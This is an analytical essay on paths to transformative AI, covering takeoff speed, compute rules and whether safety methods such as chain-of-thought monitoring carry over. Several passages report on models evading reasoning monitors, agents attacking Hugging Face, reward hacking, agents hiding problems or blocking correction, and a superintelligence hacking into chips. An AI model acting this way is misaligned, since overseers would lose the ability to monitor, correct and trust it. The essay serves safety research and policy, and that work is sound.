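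The first forecaster's invented numbers show the size of the effect. She starts with a 50% probability that continuation is enough, and that path contributes 35 of the 59 percentage points in her ten-year forecast. If transformative AI arrives within ten years, she should raise the probability that continuation was enough to about 60%. If it doesn't arrive, she should lower continuation to 36% and raise a new paradigm from 20% to 27%.

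Another participant in the debate thought an earlier deadline would be more informative. He expects growth in compute to slow around 2030 to 2032, when companies will have to build new chip factories to sustain it, and the supply of fresh text to run out at about the same time. If language models haven't fully automated AI research by then, he would take that as very strong evidence that a new paradigm is needed.

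Whether he is right depends on how confident he is that language models would have succeeded by then if they could. If the first forecaster had put that at 95% instead of 70%, a failure would cut the probability of continuation from 50% to 9%. The hybrid path would rise to 52%, and a new paradigm only to 39%. Failure by the early 2030s would therefore be a good reason to give up on scaling alone, but a much weaker reason to give up on language models.

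In a related exchange, one sceptic saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm in the next five or ten years. Another participant replied that experiments had recently become cheap at an important scale, the amount of computation a human brain performs in a lifetime. A rough estimate puts this at about 3 × 10²³ operations, nearly the same as GPT-3's training run. That much computation cost around $200,000 at the time of the exchange, and the second participant expected it to cost about $30,000 five years later. Many small teams could then try ideas at that scale.

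This argument depends on a human lifetime being the right comparison. The sceptic answered that evolution also contributed, and used far more computation. The person replying gave this some weight and put the chance of AGI within a decade at around 20% if current progress fizzles. That is about half the figure Alexander's rule gives with a three-year scale-up, and close to the 24% in the middle row of the worked example.

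### The case against AGI by 2032

An online essay from October 2025 put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. It defined AGI as a system that can think, plan, learn and solve problems as people do, learning from no more data than they need. The essay argued that language models mostly memorise and don't cope with real novelty, and that benchmarks hide this because they are limited to tasks software can grade. It cited the AAAI survey as support. It also argued that some later paradigm will do better, but is extremely unlikely to go from first idea to working AGI in seven years, even if researchers find it soon.

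One critic, who also doubts that language models will become AGI, disputed that last step. He pointed out that a method known in 2018 from a paper or two had, seven years later, attracted hundreds of billions of dollars and was solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. People in 2018 would have called such a forecast absurd. Future researchers would also start with far more computing power and better software than researchers had then.

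The essayist answered that this comparison supports the opposite conclusion, since seven years of work on language models had not produced AGI. Other comparisons suggest longer waits, such as the four decades between the mathematics of backpropagation and AlexNet. This is a fair reply to the claim that seven years is likely to be enough, but the critic claimed only that nobody can rule it out. He said he would hardly have objected to a figure of "less than 20%".

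The critic's argument is stronger. To defend a ceiling of 0.1%, the essayist has to be almost certain that no path will lead to transformative AI by 2032. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that continuing the current paradigm is enough, and a 20% chance that it gets there by 2032 if so. That gives 0.2%, twice the essayist's ceiling, before counting the other paths. The essayist also conceded that it is "basically unknowable" whether someone has already conceived the right paradigm, which is hard to reconcile with a probability as low as 0.1%.

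Some of the essay's evidence is also out of date. In the discussion that followed, the essayist pointed out that the best AI systems scored below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, but the record is now 95.8%. The point about data has held up better, since models still need far more text than a child does.

Other critics objected that AI doesn't need to learn as efficiently as people to automate their work, citing Waymo's driverless cars. The essayist replied that those cars operate only in selected areas, with remote human support. A system could fail the essay's definition of AGI and still transform society, so even a convincing case against AGI by 2032 would not rule out transformative AI by then.

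### Multiplying the obstacles

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) reached their very low estimate by a different method. They listed ten things that must all happen and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Their definition requires AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. The judges of the contest they entered put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%.

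| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Industry builds cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
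| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

These ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%. To reach even 10%, the steps would need to average about 79%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that almost any list of ten probabilities produces a low result. They defend their list by saying its steps are general enough to cover different kinds of algorithm, so it does not leave out parallel routes.

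That defence is mostly sound for the first step, which all three paths share, but weaker for the later steps because they depend on when the algorithms appear. If continuation succeeds by 2030, industry has 13 years to cut costs and build robots before 2043, but it has only two if a new paradigm succeeds in 2041. A single percentage for each later step has to average over these cases, and an early success would make several of them more likely together.

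Even so, the dispute about paradigms has little effect on their estimate. If researchers were certain to invent the algorithms and to make them learn faster than people, the total would rise only to 1.7%. The running-cost step matters more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base it mainly on the brain, which they estimate performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, far more than Byrnes thinks AGI would need. If Byrnes is right and a brain-like algorithm could run on a gaming graphics card, that step would be close to certain. Combined with certainty on the first two steps, this would raise the total to about 10%. The remaining doubt would come from robots, factories, regulation and war.

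## Takeoff, control of the technology and compute rules on each path

Experts disagree about which path is the most dangerous. Respondents to the survey by Kilian and colleagues gave the current paradigm more than twice the harm score of a new one. Steven Byrnes thinks a new paradigm would be more dangerous. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that a small group working on one will develop superintelligence with "essentially no warning".

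Both sides fear a fast takeoff, which got the highest harm score of any condition in the survey. But in respondents' scores, a fast takeoff was linked with the current paradigm and an early arms race, while a new paradigm was linked with cooperation and a wait of more than 40 years, which would give governments time to prepare. Byrnes guesses that the next paradigm will arrive in 5 to 25 years. He also doubts that a longer wait would give much warning, because few people would recognise the right line of research until shortly before it succeeded.

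The survey is weak evidence about who would build the system. Kilian and colleagues write that an individual is more likely to develop advanced AI if doing so takes few resources, for example under a new paradigm. But their network analysis grouped individual developers with the current paradigm, though it may only have separated alarming conditions from reassuring ones.

### Byrnes' argument for a sudden takeoff

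The argument has four steps:

1. A far more efficient learning algorithm exists, because the human cortex uses one.
2. Training it takes very little hardware, about a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022. One gaming graphics card might be enough, but Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten Nvidia H100 chips and to finish a run in a couple of weeks.
3. A small team can therefore build it. Once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could do the same.
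4. Getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence takes between 0 and 30 person-years of research. In calendar time that is two years at most, and possibly no time at all, if a single training run passes both points.

The run in the second step would use a thousandth of the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations that went into training GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²². If 3 × 10²³ operations cost $200,000, as in the earlier exchange about lifetime-scale experiments, it would cost only about $13,000.

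The fourth step is the most surprising. *AI 2027* also describes a fast takeoff, but it estimates that the same stretch takes millions of person-years of research, most of it done by AI systems. Byrnes' version doesn't need AI to improve itself. He argues that a brain-like system, which wouldn't start by copying human text, would look unimpressive until it could use language and do intellectual work that language models can't. By then, he thinks, its developers would have solved all the hard problems. They could make it larger and faster, run many copies and merge what the copies learned.

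No experiment supports the fourth step, or the second, which Byrnes himself calls a guess.

### Whether weaker versions would come first

In a reply to the essay, Ryan Greenblatt argued that people would build weaker versions of the new system first and probably combine them with language models. Even if the brain doesn't imitate much, developers could add imitation to get useful results sooner. He also expects the first versions to need a lot of compute. He thinks someone would use a large cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, and that this would happen more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

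Byrnes challenged his critics to name the bottleneck that would slow progress between the first impressive system and superintelligence. Greenblatt's answer is efficiency. An early system might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take time. He also argues that even a simple algorithm can take a long time to perfect. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but researchers needed many years to develop one.

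Byrnes answers that last point in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He argues that the long series of improvements to language models came from their dependence on huge amounts of data and compute, a dependence that a brain-like algorithm wouldn't share. That could be true, but it assumes the second step of his argument.

Greenblatt used Go to estimate how much a system has to improve after it reaches human level to become strongly superhuman. He puts a skilled player about 2 standard deviations above the median player, and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5 above. AlphaZero gained perhaps 2 to 4 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in compute, so he estimates that moving from the first level to the second would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For future AI at the level of top humans, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase.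 At that rate, the same improvement of 5.5 standard deviations would take about 38,000 times as much compute.

For a project that starts with ten chips, 300 times as much compute means 3,000 chips running for the same length of time, and 38,000 times as much means 380,000. A leading AI company could easily supply 3,000 chips and might manage 380,000, but a small team would need help to supply either number. Greenblatt's figures therefore don't rule out a fast takeoff, but they make it more likely that a large company would complete it.

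The disagreement predates the success of language models. In 2021, Paul Christiano debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), over Christiano's view that AI would transform the economy gradually. Yudkowsky accepted that early versions of a technology usually exist but doubted that they are useful. He noted that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but not ones that flew 80% slower.

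Even if a new system did appear suddenly, it might enter a world already full of capable AI. Christiano has argued that well-behaved AI systems could use up the opportunities a dangerous one would need, for example by fixing security holes or bidding up the price of spare computing power. Byrnes replies that opportunities depend on ability. A superintelligence could easily break into software that is secure against a moderately capable AI, even if weaker systems had spent years protecting it. This reply works only if the new system is far ahead of everything else. If Greenblatt is right about weaker versions, defenders could use those too.

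### What a compute overhang would add

A compute overhang makes the first successful algorithm more dangerous because the hardware to run many copies of it already exists. Suppose a new method needs ten chips for each training run and one chip for each copy of the finished system. A data centre with 100,000 suitable chips could do 10,000 training runs at once or run 100,000 copies. Byrnes expects the world's chips to be enough to run hundreds of millions of copies at human speed.

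The continuation path leaves less room for such a jump, because companies already use their chips for language models and most efficiency gains arrive gradually. A hybrid could produce a moderate overhang if an addition that needed little extra compute made every existing model much more useful. A new paradigm could produce a very large overhang, but only if it runs well on existing chips.

An overhang mostly benefits whoever owns the chips. If a small team's method leaked, a large company could soon train a much bigger version. Companies have copied methods quickly before. DeepSeek, for example, published R1 four months after OpenAI released o1, although OpenAI had kept o1's training method secret. Byrnes thinks the small team's system could still win by hacking into chips or buying time on them. He also thinks developers might reach superintelligence while still testing the system, before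 competitors have a product to copy, so his scenario depends on secrecy as well as efficiency.

### Who could build the system

On the continuation path, only a few companies could build the first transformative system, because the largest training runs have grown fourfold a year. Others would follow as the cost of matching it fell. A stall could spread control more widely. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios for policymakers, includes one called "Plateau". In it, developers compress leading models to run on phones, and talk of an AI arms race fades. In one ending, a late breakthrough reaches an open model, a group removes the safeguards, and hackers attack retailers and local governments. These scenarios are not evidence, but they suggest that the current paradigm leads to an arms race only as long as governments expect it to keep producing better AI.

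On the hybrid path, the leading companies have an advantage because they own the strongest models. But outsiders may be able to add a component to an open model cheaply. Turning its base model into R1 cost DeepSeek about 5% of what it had spent on the base model's final training run.

A new paradigm could come from well-funded companies or from people with only a few chips. LeCun's and Silver's companies have each raised more than $1 billion, which suggests that they expect to need more than ten chips. Even if AI needs a new paradigm, that paradigm may still take a lot of compute, and almost anyone could develop it only if Byrnes is right that it will take very little.

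### What current laws cover

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need special oversight. Regulators like the measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold and change the threshold as algorithms improve.

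California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its training compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its strictest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

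These thresholds suit the continuation path best, because the most capable models have also used the most compute. Even on that path, the thresholds exclude the compute a model uses when it answers, and some capable models fall below them. By a common rule of thumb, six operations per active weight per training token, DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is a third of the EU threshold and a sixth of GPT-4's total, yet R1 was far better than GPT-4 at contest mathematics. The largest *K2-Horizon* model took about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations before reinforcement learning.

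Hybrids raise two further problems. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model normally takes on that developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. An addition that used as little compute as R1's training would fall far below that share. A model that keeps learning after release could also cross a threshold while in use. For example, a model that started at 8 × 10²⁴ operations and used another 10²² a day to learn from its users would reach the EU threshold after 200 days.

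Byrnes' system would fall outside all these laws. It would use 2 × 10²² operations, which is 1/500 of the EU threshold and 1/5,000 of California's. The revenue test is a separate weakness, because a company like LeCun's or Silver's would be exempt from California's strictest duties as long as its revenue was low, even if it trained an enormous model.

### How fast a threshold loses its grip

If developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability, a fixed compute threshold will cover fewer and fewer of the dangerous models. The rate is disputed. Ho and colleagues' work on pretraining implies that the compute needed falls about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training, estimates that it falls between 16-fold and 60-fold a year.

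Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the compute needed for a given capability would fall more slowly if governments capped compute. The argument rests on the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the largest efficiency gains grow with scale. Algorithmic efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew. If training runs had been held at 10¹⁸ operations, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

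The table shows what these rates would mean if they continued.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to fall tenfold | Time to fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small fixed budget | 1.6-fold | 5.1 years | 10.2 years |
| Forethought, training runs held at 10¹⁸ operations | 1.9-fold | 3.6 years | 7.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
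| MIRI, low estimate | 16-fold | 10 months | 20 months |
| MIRI, high estimate | 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit within a limit of 10²⁴ if the compute it needs fell a hundredfold. Depending on the estimate, that fall could take 13 months or ten years.

MIRI's figures probably overstate the general trend. A critic of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* pointed out that the figures depend heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods by using a lot of compute. The critic expected that excluding those models would give a result close to earlier estimates. But the first model to reach a dangerous ability may well be trained inefficiently too, and a regulator needs to know how soon a model trained with less compute could match it. MIRI's figures are more relevant to that question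 than to the pace of research at the frontier.

How much this erosion matters also depends on the law's purpose. If legislators want to watch the few most advanced developers, it does little harm, because those developers keep using more compute. If they want to control every model above a certain level of danger, they have to keep lowering the threshold, which brings more small developers under the law.

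Forethought's argument makes a hard cap look more effective against further refinements of today's models, but it gives much less reassurance about a new paradigm. Most of the 155-fold gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, which is the kind of change a new paradigm might bring. The figure also applies to training runs a million times smaller than a cap of 10²⁴ would allow, and the rate could differ at the larger scale.

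### Proposals to restrict research

Because better algorithms can undermine a compute limit, some proposals would restrict research too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recommends capping training runs at 10²⁴ operations and banning some AI research. According to Forethought, the proposal describes such a ban as "controversial and normally a bad idea" but necessary in this case, partly because of the threefold yearly fall. Another proposal, *AI 2040*, would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ operations to 10³² by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress.

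Forethought objects to each proposal. If compute is capped, many improvements become less valuable and harder to notice, so a research ban is less necessary than the first proposal implies. If compute keeps growing, good methods become too obvious to miss. If nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by perhaps a hundredfold. Its case is well supported for pretraining, but Forethought has no comparable measurements for reinforcement learning.

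Enforcement is a bigger problem. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results openly. He considers a law against this almost too unlikely to discuss, and points out that US export restrictions on an algorithm failed to stop it spreading and that the government then lost in court. He would rather persuade researchers to keep dangerous ideas to themselves, as SpaceX does with its engineering, though he doubts this would gain much time.

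Limits on large training runs could also push talented people towards new algorithms. Byrnes has argued, without much confidence, that a pause in scaling would speed up algorithmic progress overall. His critics reply that better language models help researchers with every kind of AI, so a pause would also slow the search for alternatives. The effect probably depends on how large a training run a new method needs before it shows promise. A cap would delay the discovery of a method that needs a large run, but it would do little to prevent the discovery of one that shows promise in a toy model, and might send more people looking.

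A research ban would therefore be hardest to enforce in the case where it was most needed. Governments can do a lot by controlling compute alone if transformative AI takes huge training runs, but if it takes ten chips, they would have to monitor what individual researchers think up and test. Greenblatt's reply offers a possible way out, because if the first dangerous version needs a large cluster, governments could still detect it through compute rules and would have perhaps a year to act before smaller groups could copy it.

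### The paths compared

The table separates new paradigms that need large data centres from the kind that Byrnes expects, which would need little compute. "Measured" means that data support the entry, even if estimates differ.

| Factor | Continuation | Hybrid | New paradigm, much compute | New paradigm, little compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could build it first | A few large companies (argued, from measured growth in training runs) | Large companies, or outsiders using open models (argued; R1's low added cost is measured) | Large companies and well-funded start-ups (argued) | Almost any skilled small team (argued) |
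| Warning | Years of rising test scores (measured), but no agreed danger level | A possible jump when the addition works (argued) | Weaker versions first (argued) | Two years at most (argued) |
| Compute overhang | Small, because the chips are already in use (argued) | Moderate if the addition is cheap (argued) | Depends on whether existing chips suit it (argued) | Very large if existing chips suit it (argued) |
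| Rules based on training compute | Cover the leaders; cheaper models later escape (measured, rate disputed) | Can miss cheap changes to existing models (argued) | Cover large runs, but revenue tests may exempt start-ups (argued) | Fail at current thresholds (argued) |
| Restrictions on research | Less necessary if compute is capped (argued, from pretraining measurements) | Hard to enforce when models are open (argued) | Could delay discovery, especially alongside a cap (argued) | Most needed and hardest to enforce (argued) |

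## Whether safety methods carry over to each path

Compute limits can buy time, but someone still has to make the resulting AI safe. Researchers developed most of today's safety methods on language models, and the methods rely on four features of those models:

- They learned from human text, so they start with human concepts and habits.
- They write out much of their reasoning in readable language.
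- Their weights stay fixed after release, so the model people use is the one that developers tested.
- Developers can record their activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, and search them for signs of what it is doing.

A future system might lack any of these.

| Feature | If models reason in hidden states | If they keep learning after release | If they learn mainly from their own experience |
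|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on human text | Remains | Remains, but later learning can weaken its effects | Mostly lost |
| Readable reasoning | Partly or wholly lost | May change with each update | Unlikely unless developers train for it |
| Fixed weights | Remain | Lost, so developers have to keep testing | Lost if learning never stops, as Sutton wants |
| Access to activations | Remains, and matters more | Remains, but tools may need readjusting | Remains for neural networks, but the concepts may be unfamiliar |

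Hidden reasoning can appear if the current paradigm continues. Learning after release is a leading candidate for what a hybrid would add. In the new paradigm Silver and Sutton propose, systems would learn mainly from experience.

### Readable reasoning

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of harmful intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argued for relying on such monitors as one layer of protection. The 41 researchers who wrote it came from competing AI companies, universities, non-profits and the UK AI Security Institute.

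"Chain of Thought Monitorability" gives two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning can work. Models tend to think out loud even when they don't have to, and on hard tasks they need to. A transformer passes information upwards through its layers, and the only way to get a result from a late layer back to an early one is to write it down as a token and read it again. A network with 100 layers can therefore do about 100 steps in a row before it has to write something. People can usually understand what the model writes because it learned to write from human text.

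Korbak and colleagues called the chance to monitor models' written reasoning fragile. More reinforcement learning might make that reasoning less legible, and new architectures might make it unnecessary for models to write it out. They also warned that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence that a model is safe. They asked companies to measure how well people can monitor each model, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release.

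In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' poor control over their reasoning as good news for safety. But in September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its monitorability had decreased. In tests, Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI told it to. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to check a model's alignment besides reading its reasoning.

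The same document describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra got about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Both findings can be true and the risk can still be higher. Suppose an older model misbehaves on 200 tasks in a million and monitors catch 90% of the cases, leaving 20 undetected. If a newer model misbehaves on only 100 but monitors catch 70%, 30 go undetected. Flags may also fall partly because the monitor misses more of the misbehaviour.

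According to OpenAI's system card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi, the model is even better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Monitors that also watched its actions could still catch specific attempts at sabotage or escape.

Part of the concern is about architecture. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reports that Astra sends information through some of its layers several times before it writes anything. If a 100-layer network ran 20 of its layers ten times each, it could do 280 steps between tokens instead of 100. Studies have found that such designs can match standard transformers with 50% to 90% less computing power, so companies have a strong reason to use them.

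Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Several experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since competitors might go further. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that reading chains of thought was one of the few ways to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July.

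Pachocki also expected monitoring to get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and his team later found evidence for this. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better pretraining and some architectural changes increased what models can do without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase how well models control what they write. They call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they scale. Developers could therefore lose this safety method even on the continuation path.

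Training might slow or reverse the loss of monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its final output. They tried it on three test models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, and all three improved. Nobody has yet shown that this works on a leading model, and it can't help with a system that has no written reasoning.

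For systems with hidden reasoning, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a second model to translate that reasoning into text. Someone would then have to check the translations. Alternatively, it says, the most advanced AI systems could "keep looking like LLMs", which would mean choosing a path for the sake of safety. One company can't make that choice for the others, so Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

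### Models that keep learning

Safety tests run before release apply to one set of weights. If the weights change every day, the results gradually go out of date, even when nobody is trying to make the model unsafe.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) treats the weakening of safe behaviour as a basic property of further training, because harmless data can also cause it. It cites an early study by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, which trained a safety-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2 on an ordinary set of instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 0.3% to about 16%. Llama 2 is old, and newer models may hold up better.

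Methods that stop a model from forgetting its skills may not preserve its alignment. Most aim to maintain scores on earlier tasks, but a model could keep all its programming ability while losing some of its caution. According to *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), one likely cause is that new learning disturbs weights that safe behaviour depends on.

There is also the problem that the target moves. Laws and social norms change, and developers discover new failures that they need to correct. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, expresses the task as minimising

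L = L_pref + λR − γM

Here L_pref measures how badly the model meets current preferences, R measures how far it has moved from behaviour that developers approved earlier, and M is an optional term for a memory of past preferences. The weights λ and γ set how much R and M matter. A large λ preserves good behaviour but also makes old mistakes harder to correct. R also offers little guidance in situations that nobody has assessed, and a model that learns on the job will often face them.

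Small risks add up when updates are frequent. If each daily update had a 0.1% chance of breaking an important safeguard, independently of the others, the chance of at least one break within a year would be about 31%. Developers could test every update and go back to an earlier version if it failed. Testing this often is practical for one shared model, but much harder if each customer has a separately trained copy. *In-Cell Learning* proposes limits on how far the weights can move, which might reduce the number of tests needed.

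The tests may also be too narrow. *Unforgotten Safety* defines a model as safety-aligned if it responds safely to every prompt in a chosen set. An agent that learned to mislead customers over a year of running a sales team could still pass such a test.

### Byrnes' case against reward-driven agents

Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that language models are comparatively safe because pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. If people usually write "thank you" in some situation, the network becomes more likely to write it there too. By contrast, someone who sees a stranger queue for ice cream learns how to get ice cream but joins the queue only if she wants some. An agent that learned purely from rewards would likewise treat everything it found out about people as information about how to achieve its goals.

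Byrnes uses a partly made-up example to illustrate how much language models owe to imitation. In his example, a network with random weights has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a correct proof of a difficult theorem. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, human feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning to 30%. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the improvement. Later training mostly selects among patterns that the model copied from people, and people who write kindly are seldom secretly planning to betray the reader. He therefore accepts that a language model that seems nice probably is, although he expects reinforcement learning to make this less true because it rewards success however the model achieves it.

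A brain-like agent wouldn't start with decent behaviour copied from people. Its developers would have to write a reward function, and the agent would learn to pursue what the code rewards, which may not be what they meant. For example, a program that played Tetris once paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing. Punishing bad behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can also avoid punishment by not getting caught.

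Byrnes also doubts that weaker AI systems could supervise an agent that keeps learning. Suppose the agent has spent six months planning a new company. A supervisor that checks one decision in a thousand would have to learn most of what the agent has learned to judge whether that decision is sensible.

He is less pessimistic than some of his colleagues, because developers will at least be able to choose the reward function. He guesses that the human brain's version of compassion and respect for norms would fit into dozens or hundreds of lines of code. Nobody knows what those lines are, and finding them is one of his main research interests.

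Byrnes argues convincingly that the good behavior of language models is little evidence of how systems that never learned from people would behave. He has less support for his prediction that reward-driven agents will scheme against us by default. Examples like the Tetris program show that agents exploit loopholes, but not that they make long-term plans to deceive.

In a comment on the essay, Ryan Greenblatt disagrees about how much would be lost. He writes that training on human feedback, interpretability (the study of a network's internal workings) and control would all transfer to agents like MuZero. Control means limiting the harm an AI could do if it tried, for example by restricting its permissions.

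Experiments on AlphaZero support him on interpretability. In 2022, DeepMind researchers and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik found many human chess concepts in its network, although it was trained without any human games. A later team extracted concepts that appeared to be new and taught them to four grandmasters, who got better at solving positions based on them. Chess is a narrow domain, but these results show that a system can learn entirely from its own experience and still be partly understandable.

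In 2017, years before InstructGPT, Paul Christiano and colleagues used human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Byrnes replies that in language models, feedback only nudges behaviour that already exists. A brain-like agent would have to build all its behaviour from the reward, and would be much better at finding flaws in whatever network predicts human approval. Control methods transfer more easily, because restricting an agent's permissions doesn't depend on how it learned. A far more capable agent would still be harder to contain.

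Byrnes' argument also applies to the other paths. He thinks that if language models did reach AGI, they would need much more reinforcement learning and continual learning to get there, and would therefore lose the features that make them safe now.

### Safety built into the objective

Yann LeCun argues that his "objective-driven" systems could be safer than language models by design. They plan with a world model and choose the actions that best meet their objectives overall. Developers can include safety rules, which he calls guardrails, among those objectives.

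A kitchen robot carrying a knife could take a 4-second route that passes close to a child or a 9-second route that doesn't. If each second adds 1 penalty point and passing near a person with a knife adds 100, the short route totals 104 points and the long one 9, so the robot takes the longer route. A user can't persuade the robot to ignore the rule, because the rule is part of every calculation rather than a habit learned from text. Developers could also change the rule without retraining the robot, and inspect a plan before the robot acts.

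These are real advantages, but the guardrail depends on accurate predictions. If the world model puts the child in the wrong place, the quick route gets a cost of 4 points and the robot takes it. Rules such as "don't deceive anyone" are also much harder to express as a cost than distance from a knife.

In a 2023 critique, Byrnes argued that LeCun's proposal leaves the main alignment problem unsolved. LeCun's 2022 design includes fixed, built-in drives and a trained "critic" that predicts how well future situations will satisfy them. LeCun has not specified which drives would give the agent good objectives, but he suggested social ones, such as pleasure at seeing happy faces. Byrnes objects that a clever agent could satisfy such a drive by manipulating people, and that the critic could misjudge plans unlike any it had seen.

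In 2025, Byrnes made a similar objection to Silver and Sutton's plan to let user feedback adjust an agent's rewards. Under their plan, if an agent told to make paperclips started using too many resources, people would show concern and the reward function would change. Byrnes replies that a capable agent would foresee the change. Because the change would stop it from getting what it currently wants, the agent would have a reason to hide the problem or prevent people from intervening. Frequent correction should work well for agents too weak to interfere with it, so early success would not show that the method is safe for stronger ones.

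### An AI without goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to avoid building agents where possible. In 2025, he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains the world without trying to change it. He founded the non-profit LawZero that year to develop it.

Scientist AI has two main parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data and estimates how probable each one is. An inference system then uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Scientist AI would treat human statements as evidence, not as examples to imitate. If a company's website claims that a drug works, the system would try to explain why the company wrote this, and the claim being true would be only one possible explanation.

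Bengio wants to use Scientist AI for research and as a safeguard on other AI. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm and block it if that probability was above a set limit. The limit would have to be very strict. If agents took 10 million actions a day and the safeguard allowed any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of harm, it could still let through up to ten harmful actions a day on average.

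People could turn a question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out that action. Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge this risk. Companies also earn money from agents, so they may not wait for an alternative that only answers questions. Nobody has shown that the probabilities such a system gives would remain trustworthy on questions people can't check.

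Scientist AI could be a hybrid, because its training objective would be new but LawZero planned to start from open models. It could be useful even if it never outperformed ordinary agents, as long as it was good enough to supervise them.

### Dividing the work

Optimism about alignment often depends on the current paradigm. In *How hard a problem is alignment?*, an alignment researcher guesses that the field has done 10% to 20% of the necessary work, and attributes this optimism mainly to the properties of language models. If another kind of system replaced them, much of that progress might no longer apply.

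A simple model shows why a few more people might prepare for a new paradigm. Suppose 950 researchers work on the safety of language models and 50 on the safety of new paradigms, and the value of adding a researcher to either group is inversely proportional to the group's size. A forecaster who gives a new paradigm a 20% chance, and the other two paths 80% together, would compare 0.2/50 with 0.8/950. If both kinds of work were equally productive, the next researcher would be almost five times as valuable in the smaller group. If work on systems that don't exist yet were less than about a fifth as productive, she would add more to the larger one.

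Safety research on a new paradigm may well be unproductive before that paradigm exists. Researchers can't run experiments on a system that nobody has built, and they may prepare for the wrong one. Much of the safety work before 2020 assumed agents that pursue literal reward functions, but the language models that arrived later followed ordinary instructions fairly well. Future AI systems might also do this research much faster once the new kind of system exists. Detailed work on how to make brain-like AI safe could even help someone build it.

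The case for starting early is strongest if the transition is fast. Byrnes forecasts at most two years between the first impressive system and superintelligence, which would leave little time to train researchers, let alone solve a problem that has been open for decades. He also points out that we already have one brain-like system to study, the brain itself. And the history of human feedback shows that a method developed on simple agents can become important in a paradigm its inventors didn't foresee.

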